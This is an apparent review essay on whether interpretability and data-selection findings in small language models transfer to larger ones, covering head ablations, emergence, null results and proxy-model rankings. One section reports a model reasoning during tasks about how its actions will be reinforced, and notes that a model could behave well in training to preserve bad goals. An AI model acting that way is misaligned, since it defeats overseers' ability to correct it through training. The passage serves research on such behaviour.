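*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B to test whether models of equal size agree, as they should if size were the main reason that ablation results change. Each model uses about a billion parameters to process a token. OLMoE has 7 billion in total because it uses expert routing, but it otherwise resembles OLMo in design and training data. On the Mary-and-John task (IOI), all three score the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts.

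Xu chose heads by where they attend. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Candidate name movers attend from the end of the sentence mostly to the right name, and candidate S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the repeated name. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a mean ablation of each class. Accuracy is how often the model ranked the right name first among all tokens.

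| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Ablating previous-token heads has the largest effect in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. Only the induction heads give a consistent result, with almost no effect in any of the models. Xu compared the two five-head ablations with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The effect of ablating the name movers in OLMoE is well outside the random range (mean −0.5, standard deviation 5.1), but the effect in OLMo is not (mean −9.6, standard deviation 8.8).

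Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Before any ablation, OLMoE's accuracy was 58.6%, because on about 41% of prompts it ranked some other word above both names. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether it produces a name at all. Ablating its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured by logit difference, these heads matter a great deal in OLMoE, as they do in GPT-2 Small.

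Redundancy accounts for more of the difference between models. Ablating the name-mover candidates in Pythia slightly improved accuracy, and Xu concludes that they merely reflect an answer the model has already worked out. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition candidates cut accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6% and turned the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the wrong name. Xu contrasts Pythia with GPT-2 Small, where name movers are supposed to be the main cause of the model's answer. However, ablating them in GPT-2 Small also does little damage, because of self-repair.

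The result for previous-token heads is harder to explain away. Ablating them nearly eliminated the skill in Pythia but did not impair it in the other two models. Tigges and colleagues had found one broad algorithm for IOI across the Pythia family. Xu's results don't contradict that, since two models can follow the same steps while depending to different degrees on the heads that feed into the first step. But nobody could have ranked the importance of these classes of heads in OLMo by studying Pythia.

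Xu's figures for GPT-2 Small conflict with earlier work. In Xu's tests, the model scored the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in the 2022 IOI study. The right name was its top prediction on 13% of prompts, compared with 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. Xu takes the low scores to mean that a model this small can't do the task.

Xu's prompts follow the standard pattern, so their wording doesn't explain the gap. Tokenization might explain some of it. Xu chose names, places and objects that are single tokens in each of the three larger models but didn't check this for GPT-2, and a name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens would distort the scoring. Since most common first names are single tokens in GPT-2, a fault elsewhere in the test seems at least as likely. Several studies have measured a large logit difference in GPT-2 Small on this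 task, so Xu's result is weak evidence that the model can't do it. The GPT-2 result doesn't affect the comparison between the three larger models.

### Three more tasks

Xu ran the same kind of comparison on three other tasks. In the "greater-than" task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must choose a number above 32. Before ablation, all three models did this almost perfectly. Ablating the five heads that attend most to the "32" lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. It also shrank OLMo's margin between valid and invalid numbers by 2.0 logits, so the heads had an effect that accuracy did not capture.

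Ablation had opposite effects in different models on a task whose prompt states where two people live and then asks about one of them. Xu selected heads that attend to the correct city. Ablating the top five lowered accuracy by 27 points in OLMo and 9 in OLMoE, but raised it from 49% to 86% in Pythia. Four of the five Pythia heads mainly attend to the first token of the text, and all five individually harmed performance on the task. When Xu excluded heads that mainly attend to the first token, the new set did support the task in Pythia, but the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered in OLMo.

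The third task was to continue sequences such as days and months. The five candidate heads were often in the first layer, and ablating random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy nearly as much. In OLMo, accuracy fell by 81 points when the candidate heads were ablated and by an average of 58 points when random ones were. Most of that 81-point drop is therefore not evidence that the candidate heads specialise in counting up.

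Xu's summary of the results is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share both the same leading class of heads and the same size of effect. This summary makes the models sound more different than they are, because effect sizes would rarely match even between similar models. On the question about cities, for instance, previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38).

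Ablating previous-token heads also had the largest effect in OLMoE on the other two of these three tasks, and Xu proposes that models with expert routing build many skills on top of these heads. This hypothesis rests on one model, and part of the evidence for it is weak. On the greater-than task, ablating previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the task's own heads, but ablating the task's own heads had the larger effect on logit difference. Xu names other expert-routing models that could be used to test the idea.

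### Attention type

Venkatesh credits grouped-query attention with concentrating skills in fewer heads in Qwen2.5. Each head has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. Queries and keys together determine where a head attends, and the values are what it copies from there. For copying, Venkatesh reports 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B.

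Those two numbers may be counts of different things. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each set of keys and values, and according to an appendix, ablating a shared head disables its whole group. Six ablations could therefore have disabled from 6 to 36 query heads, depending on how many groups they fell in, and 36 is more than the 22 heads in Pythia.

The location of the decisive heads is another reason for doubt. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, they are in the first layer for both factual recall and IOI, and the head numbers in the paper imply that, within each model, the same shared set of keys and values is decisive for both tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing this set reduced factual accuracy to 1.7%. The ablation may damage processing in general, which is a simpler explanation than two unrelated skills depending on the same specialised component. Venkatesh reports that ablating heads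 in other layers did no such harm, so not every ablation breaks the model, but this one could still cause general damage. Measuring the loss on ordinary text, as Wang did, would help to establish whether it does.

The paper gives two different counts for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the three models. The main text says it took eight ablations to break factual recall, but the results table lists one. Venkatesh claims that factual recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from a skill with some backup to one with a single bottleneck. If the correct count is one, it is not evidence of such a change. A separate test does suggest a difference between the models, since ablating the entire first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two.

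Even if the counts were consistent, the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention type, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 were also trained on different data and, in the factual task, given differently worded questions. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

### Comparing numbers

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) also provides indirect evidence on this question. It tested six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". The models were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each uses grouped-query attention and answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

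Bhardia and colleagues used patching instead of ablation. They ran a model on a question whose answer is "No", replaced one attention head's output with its output on the same question with the numbers swapped, and measured how far the answer moved towards "Yes". A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in the same layer scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The other Qwen models also had one or two leading heads. The researchers conclude that these heads create the "greater than" signal in Qwen, whereas in Llama and Gemma the signal appears earlier and many components contribute to it.

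The patching scores alone don't separate the families so neatly. Llama's top two heads scored 0.23 and 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where they scored 0.22 and 0.13. Only Gemma, where the top two scored 0.08 and 0.07, looks clearly spread out. The case that Llama is also spread out depends on a second test, in which the researchers plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, questions with different answers separated only after the layer with the leading heads. They began to separate two layers before the top-scoring head in Llama and several layers before it in Gemma. A plot like this can miss a signal along a less prominent direction, so the signal may be present earlier in Qwen than it seems.

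In all six models, patching the position of each number's first digit changed the answer, so every model is sensitive to the most significant digit. This result about what information the models use held across families, even though the evidence for a common set of heads did not. If Gemma's mechanism is spread over many heads, grouped-query attention can't be enough to concentrate a skill in a few heads.

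### Neurons whose effect reverses

Most of the differences so far are in the size of an effect, but its direction can also change, even within one model family. GPT-2 models have a few "entropy neurons", or confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer. They write strongly to the residual stream, but in directions that hardly affect which token scores highest. By making the stream larger, they cause normalization to shrink all the logits together, which makes the model less confident without changing the ranking. If the stream grows by 10%, a logit difference of 3.56 shrinks to 3.24, and the odds in favour of the right name fall from about 35 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

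Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ablated the three strongest such neurons in several GPT-2 models. GPT-2 Medium became more confident: the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability) fell by more than 3%, while its loss changed by only 0.1%. The researchers then repeated the ablation in a version of the model retrained to work without normalization. It had no effect there, which supports the account of how the neurons work.

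In GPT-2 XL, the ablation changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Baroni and colleagues describe the change in GPT-2 XL as an increase in confidence instead of a decrease, which is hard to reconcile with their result for GPT-2 Medium, where the ablation lowered entropy and so also raised confidence. The most natural reading is that removing the neurons makes the smaller models more confident and GPT-2 XL less confident. Either way, the researchers selected the neurons in every model by the same weight features, so finding a component with those features in a larger model is not enough to predict even the sign of its effect.

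### Which claims travel best

Claims about particular heads, and about how much damage removing them does, have held up least often across models. For example, the top five induction heads do most of the copying in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. Claims about which class of head matters most held up little better in Xu's comparison. Claims about larger groups of heads have held up more often, as have claims about algorithms, such as those of Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues on indirect object identification (IOI). Findings about particular heads do sometimes transfer. Gao and Gao found that some heads with the same numbers do the same job in several Qwen3 models.

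Part of this pattern follows from logic, because if a specific claim implies a broader one, the broader one must be at least as probable. For example, "These thirty heads do the copying in GPT-2 Small" implies that some group of heads does. But the broader claim is close to certain for any transformer that can copy from earlier text, because attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. The experiment in GPT-2 Small therefore adds almost no evidence for it.

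A claim is more useful as a forecast if it could easily have been false. For a new model, it would be risky to predict that about an eighth of the heads carry nearly all of the copying and that random sets of the same size carry almost none. That prediction roughly fits GPT-2 Medium but fails in GPT-2 Large, where the group is twice as large a share of the heads and the controls are worse. Claims about algorithms are often a good compromise. One example is that the model finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. This rules out many other ways of doing the task but doesn't depend on how many heads are involved.

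None of these comparisons shows that size itself causes a result to change. Within the GPT-2 and Pythia families, models differ in size but share training data, yet the two families respond differently. Comparing OLMo with OLMoE comes close to isolating the effect of expert routing, but Xu had only one training run of each. *Same behavior, different mechanism* found that even models of GPT-2 Small's size can need different numbers of heads for IOI. With a single run per design, a difference between two models could come from their random starting weights as easily as from their size or architecture.

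## What follows when the small model cannot do the task or the ablation shows nothing?

Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer transformers, but they did find them in two-layer ones. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the one-layer result that transformers don't learn to copy this way. The positive result is much safer, because a single two-layer model with an induction head is enough to show that such heads don't need dozens of layers, whatever researchers find in other models.

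One small model can disprove the claim that no model has a mechanism, or the claim that every model has it. The second claim is harder to disprove, because a well-controlled ablation can establish that a part of the model matters, but an ablation that shows nothing (a null result) rarely establishes that a mechanism is missing. The model may be unable to do the task, or its score may have no room to fall, as with GPT-2 Small's accuracy on arithmetic. Other components may compensate for what was removed, or the researcher may have removed too little. Even if the mechanism is missing, a larger model may have it, as the larger Pythia models have the IOI algorithm that Pythia-70M never learned.

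### How much a null is worth

The weight of a null depends on the power of the test, which is the probability of a positive result when the effect is real. Suppose that S, the claim about the small model, starts with a probability of 0.5, and that the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) Then

P(S|null) = (1 − power) × 0.5 / [(1 − power) × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5]

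| Power of the test | P(S) before | P(S) after a positive result | P(S) after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A null result from the weak test changes the probability by only about one percentage point, while a positive result still changes it by 17 points.

The effect on L, the claim about the large model, is even smaller. With the earlier values of P(L|S) = 0.6 and P(L|not S) = 0.15, a null from the strong test lowers P(L) from 0.375 to 0.23, and a null from the weak test lowers it to 0.37. If models tend to acquire the skill as they grow, P(L|not S) might instead be 0.5, and even a null from the strong test would lower P(L) only from 0.55 to 0.52.

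Researchers usually raise statistical power by adding examples, but this helps only when the problem is noise. Testing the three name movers on a million sentences would estimate the 5% drop very precisely, but the drop would be just as misleading.

### Ten features or a hundred

A study of agent memory shows how much a careful null result can miss. An AI agent that works over many conversations needs to keep notes, and the open-source program mem0 does this with three kinds of call to a language model. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore each one, and Read answers a question from the stored facts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for each operation in four Qwen-3 models.

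The researchers ablated features instead of attention heads. The features came from transcoders, auxiliary networks that each imitate one MLP layer using many features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. For each operation, the researchers set the ten most recurrent features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's own top prediction. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from zeroing random active features in the same layers, averaged over 60 held-out examples.

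| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

At 0.6 billion parameters, Write and Read show no detectable effect. This null result is more informative than most. The 95% interval for Write runs from −0.003 to 0.011, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the result, and the method can detect effects in a model this small, since it finds a clear one for Manage. The same order appeared in Google's Gemma-3, where the effect for Write was 0.06 at 1 billion parameters and 0.29 at 4 billion.

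Still, the null result rules out only a sizeable effect of those ten features, acting through the MLP layers, under mem0's prompts. It doesn't show that the small model can't write or read memories. With mem0, the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly, and Mao and colleagues traced only cases in which the operation had succeeded. Those successes could come from the attention heads, whose patterns the method holds fixed, or from many features that each have a small effect. When the researchers switched to A-MEM, a memory program whose Write step has the model write keywords and tags instead of sentences, the same 0.6-billion-parameter model showed a sizeable effect for Write.

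They also tried a much broader ablation, zeroing the features that account for 80% of the influence in their maps of Write and Read. The smallest model's recall of facts hardly changed, from 54.0% to 53.6%. This is little support for the null, because the broader test can evidently miss Write and Read features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, where the ten-feature test does detect them, the broader ablation raised recall from 92.2% to 96.8%.

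The decline after 4 billion parameters is another place to go wrong. Judged by ten features, Write in the 8-billion model has only a third of the effect it has in the 4-billion model. Widening the ablation changes the comparison:

| Features ablated (Write) | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| 20 | 0.729 | 0.260 | 0.383 |
| 50 | 0.702 | 0.297 | 0.426 |
| 100 | 0.721 | 0.358 | 0.410 |

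The effect of ablation levels off after about 20 features in the 4-billion model but is still rising at 100 in the 8-billion model. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the work over more features and haven't lost it. The sweep supports the first claim, but it is unknown whether ablating a thousand features would close the rest of the gap. Some of the gap may come from the tools, because the 4- and 8-billion models were studied with a different kind of transcoder from the other two. In a check on Gemma-3 4B, changing the kind of transcoder lowered the effect for Write from 0.29 to 0.20.

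A fixed budget can therefore produce a null result in the larger model too. Manage falls from 0.259 in the smallest model to 0.048 in the largest. A slightly noisier experiment would have detected no effect at 14 billion parameters, and someone might have reported that the small-model finding failed to transfer.

### Failing with the right parts

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the opposite combination, in which a model fails at a task but already has part of the mechanism for it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

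Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a" over "an". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. Not knowing the coming word doesn't seem to be why the models failed. In a similar task about numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

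Ablation doesn't help on a prompt that the model already gets wrong. Hanna and Ameisen instead multiplied the activity of the planning features, such as those for "accountant", by five. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models became much better at choosing "an", while amplifying random features didn't help. So the planning features could produce the right answer in models that often failed to give it. The smallest models seldom had any such features active. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model can therefore make the same mistake on a prompt even though only the 8-billion model has a mechanism worth looking for in larger models.

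### Do abilities appear suddenly with size?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that many abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. If every skill instead improved smoothly with size, a null result in a small model would at least suggest that the skill is weak there, and you could use a trend across a few sizes to estimate when to expect it.

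Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change. GPT-3's developers had misdiagnosed a null result, even though their model was more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2 Small.

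A year later, the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo), argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and it gets each digit right independently with probability p. Its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like the sudden appearance of a skill. According to Quanta Magazine, the improvement in addition became gradual with measures that track the digits.

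On this view, the small model's null result is mostly a scoring problem, which is easy to fix by rerunning the ablation and scoring the probability of the right answer. This is also why a proxy model that only guesses can sometimes be useful for forecasting. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on six of their tasks improved in small models whose accuracy hadn't moved. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer in which small errors can add up.

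Later evidence supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, including MMLU, with continuous measures. Performance still began to improve only once a model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. Some thresholds depend on architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. A null result is certain in a model with fewer layers, so it provides no information about a deeper one.

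Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third account, which I find the most useful for judging nulls.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers of several sizes, about 200 times per size, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. They tested whether each model could add numbers longer than any in its training. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to do this and those that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could have seen a sudden jump.

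The shallowest models to succeed had three layers, well below the depth at which most runs did. A null result from a single run, such as GPT-2 Small, can therefore be bad luck. If a fifth of runs at some size learn a skill, a single model will lack it 80% of the time, and ten models will all lack it 11% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never relearned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much, so the claim that large models'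 jumps arise this way is itself an extrapolation from small models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism. We therefore cannot assume from a null result in GPT-2 Small that a better measure will reveal the skill, or that a larger model will suddenly acquire it.

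### A behaviour with no small counterpart

Some behaviours don't occur in small models, so there is nothing to ablate. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes one in a Chinese model. The model's base has roughly 700 billion parameters (Business Standard, *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*), about 5,600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. While working on ordinary test tasks that didn't mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

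Apollo Research, where Højmark and Newman work, said it had never seen a model do this before. *Misaligned!*, by thezvi, quotes that statement and a commentator who was surprised by it. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model developed the habit during reinforcement learning, as it learned to think about what its graders reward. OpenAI has reported elaborate reasoning of this kind by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

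GPT-2 Small was never trained with reinforcement learning and can't write a coherent argument about its own future. We would therefore expect it not to show the behaviour, whether or not the guess about reinforcement learning is right. A training ablation at that size would be equally uninformative, because the behaviour would be absent with or without the training ingredient being tested.

A stand-in of that size would still have two uses. A researcher could train it so that one output in a thousand contains sentences about being reinforced, then test whether a search by ablation finds the components responsible. This would test the search method but would not explain why GLM-5.3 reasons this way, since the researcher would have put the behaviour there. A more ambitious use would be to train small models by reinforcement on a simple game in which each move affects later training. If one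 of them learned to take this into account, it would refute the idea that doing so requires hundreds of billions of parameters, though a failure by all of them would show almost nothing.

Researchers could instead study GLM-5.3 directly, since its developer, Z.ai, said it would release the weights. Statistical power is a problem there too. Apollo detected the reasoning in about one or two of every thousand runs. At 1.5 per thousand, the intact model would show no such reasoning in 200 runs 74% of the time, so a researcher who saw none in 200 runs after ablating a component would learn very little. Reducing that 74% to 5% takes about 2,000 runs.

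## Do small training experiments predict the outcome of large training runs?

A developer choosing between 25 collections of training text usually trains a small proxy model on each, ranks the collections by how well those models perform, and uses the top-ranked one for the large run. Some of these comparisons are plain ablations, such as a standard collection with and without its computer code. Normally nobody finds out whether the choice was right, because no large model is trained on the other collections. A few research groups have done those runs too, so their small-model rankings can be compared with the large-model results.

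### Scoring a ranking

Suppose the small and large models rank four datasets like this, where 1 is best:

| Dataset | Rank, small models | Rank, large models | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n items is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

In this example, the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A simpler score is decision accuracy, the share of pairs that the small models rank correctly. In this example it is five out of six, or 83%, while guessing would average 50%.

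A high score doesn't guarantee that a developer will pick the best option. The developer in the example would pick A, although B is better at scale. If C and D had swapped places in the large models instead, both scores would be unchanged, but A would be the right choice. Some studies therefore also report regret, which is how much worse the chosen option does in the large model than the best one.

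### How often the small models are right

In the largest public test of this kind, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Ranking the datasets by the results of the 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest ones, gave the right order for about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets.

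The average combines benchmarks with very different results. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, rankings were informative with 100,000 times less compute than the large runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost no runs smaller than the large ones were informative. Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this difference by comparing how much scores vary between runs on the same dataset (noise) with how much they vary between datasets (spread). Even at 1 billion parameters, the noise on most tasks reached two percentage points for some datasets, so a one-point difference between two datasets means little. Some of the 60 wrong pairs are probably near-ties.

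### Why one training recipe for all datasets misleads

*DataDecide* trained all models of a given size with the same settings, which looks like the fair way to compare datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it isn't. In practice, the team that trains the large model tunes the settings to whichever dataset it receives, so the useful question is which dataset is best after tuning. (Neither this Wang nor the others in this section wrote the IOI study.)

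The researchers tested 23 datasets. Ten were variants of the Pile, a public text collection, including six that each left out one source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. The rest were well-known web collections and versions with stricter or looser filtering. For the proxies, the researchers trained models from scratch on each dataset, using GPT-2 Small's architecture and two other small designs. The targets were GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B, which they tuned separately for every dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

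The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered most. At the usual rates, the proxies' dataset rankings had a correlation of less than 0.75 with those of the tuned GPT-2 Large. At rates below 0.0001, about a third of the usual value for GPT-2 Small, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy designs. The lower rates also led to better dataset choices. At the usual rates, choosing a dataset from the top of the proxies' ranking could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25.

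A fixed learning rate misleads because each dataset has its own best learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on six mixtures of cleaner and messier web text. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70% cleaner text looked best. With the learning rate tuned, the half-and-half mixture was best, beating the 70% mixture by more than 0.05 in loss. These models were all the same size, which shows that small experiments can rank datasets wrongly even without a change in scale.

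To see why a low rate helps, consider a single training step with learning rate η. The loss on the test text changes by approximately

change = −ηa + ½η²b

The number a measures how well a step that fits the training data also reduces the loss on the test text. The number b measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. With invented values for two datasets:

| Dataset | a | b | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.1 |
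|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | −0.0096 | −0.060 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | −0.0079 | −0.070 |

Dataset A reduces the loss more than B at the low learning rate, but less at the high one. When η is small, its square is tiny, so the ranking depends almost entirely on a. The values of a also correlate strongly between model sizes. Wang, Wu and colleagues summed them over the first 2,000 training steps and found a correlation above 0.98 between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large at low learning rates. They also proved that low learning rates preserve the ranking in much simpler networks, where only the last layer is trained, if the network is wide enough, but the proof doesn't cover transformers.

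A model trained at such a low learning rate learns very little, so this method may mostly measure how closely each dataset resembles the test text. That would work well on the main test, which used held-out text from the Pile, the source of ten of the datasets, but it might work less well for data whose benefits appear only after long training. However, the low rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate benchmarks. The more serious limit is that GPT-2 Large has only about six times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

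### Proxies that can't do the task

A small proxy model can be useful even if it scores poorly on a benchmark. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large models on ten datasets and compared their losses on several test sets. The 57-million-parameter proxies used 175 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter reference models, but the two sets of losses generally rose and fell together from one dataset to the next. Small proxies' losses tracked those of the large models even on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of common sense on which the small proxies answered no better than chance.

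However, the smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute than the large runs, poorly predicted results on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The ten datasets were also easier to rank than two versions of the same web crawl, because they differed more from each other and included single sources such as Wikipedia.

The text used to measure loss also matters. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a small model's loss on generic text correlates poorly with later performance on tasks. *DataDecide* instead measured the probability that small models assigned to the right answer to each benchmark question. This raised decision accuracy from roughly chance to 80% on two coding benchmarks, but it helped on two mathematics benchmarks only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability. Developers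 usually want to know how many problems the large model will solve, and a forecast of probabilities doesn't show that.

Mathematical performance is hard to predict from small models because their results can move in the opposite direction from those of larger models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measured models' accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, at different points in training. Larger models improved steadily as they saw more text, while the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters fluctuated and, on average, fell.

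Their remedy, rBridge, changes what the small model has to predict. A frontier model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The researchers then measure how unlikely the small model finds each token of that reasoning, and weight the tokens by the frontier model's own confidence:

token score = −log p(token) × w(token)

Here p is the small model's probability and w is the weight. Written-out reasoning resembles ordinary training text more than a bare answer does, so it suits a model that has only learned to continue text. The weights are meant to make the reasoning steps count more than line breaks and numbering.

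rBridge used proxy models with under 100 million parameters to predict which of two *DataDecide* datasets would produce the better 1.2-billion-parameter model. It was right for 80.8% of pairs, as measured on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one on science and one on common sense. The best rival measure needed at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Koh and colleagues left MATH500 out of this test because its scores are too noisy even at 1.2 billion parameters.

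They did include mathematics when they used a 1-billion-parameter proxy to forecast the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But that test compared different amounts of text from one source. Small and large models both tend to improve as training continues, so their scores would agree to some extent anyway. The only evidence from larger models on different datasets is one additional dataset tested at 7 billion parameters. It is still mostly unknown whether small proxies can rank datasets by how much mathematical reasoning a large model will learn from them.

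### Trends over several sizes

All rankings from a single size share a weakness. If option A is better in small models and B is better in large ones, a more careful experiment at the small size will only make the wrong answer more certain. The alternative is to train each option at several sizes and extrapolate, usually with a scaling law such as

L(C) = L∞ + αC^(−γ)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α and γ describe how quickly the rest shrinks.

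In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to small-model results and extrapolating to the large size. Surprisingly, none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single small size with the same compute. This is probably because few pairs of datasets really changed order between the small and large sizes, so there was little for the curves to correct, and every extrapolation adds some error.

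Trends help when the best choice shifts steadily with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a scarce collection of 100 million tokens during training. On one collection of scientific and mathematical text, 16 repetitions beat 8 in a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions beat 16 by about half a nat in all twelve paired runs, despite half as much training. In their account, the harm from repetition grows faster with model size than the benefit does.

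They then tried to forecast the shift for medical papers (PubMed) and court decisions (Caselaw). Before training the larger models, they fitted a trend for each of seven repetition counts across models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, and fixed a shortlist of the three most promising counts for each dataset.

| Text | Larger model | Three best counts at 80M | Shortlist from trends | Best count in the larger model |
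|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 200M | 12, 16, 24 | 8, 12, 16 | 12 |
| PubMed | 520M | 12, 16, 24 | 4, 8, 12 | 8 |
| Caselaw | 200M | 16, 24, 32 | 12, 16, 24 | 12 |
| Caselaw | 520M | 16, 24, 32 | 8, 12, 16 | 12 |

The shortlists chosen from the trends included the best count all four times, while the three best counts at 80 million parameters included it only once. A random shortlist of three from seven would include it 43% of the time, so four successes are encouraging but not overwhelming evidence. At 520 million parameters, reusing the best count from 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on PubMed and 2.49 on Caselaw, both very large increases.

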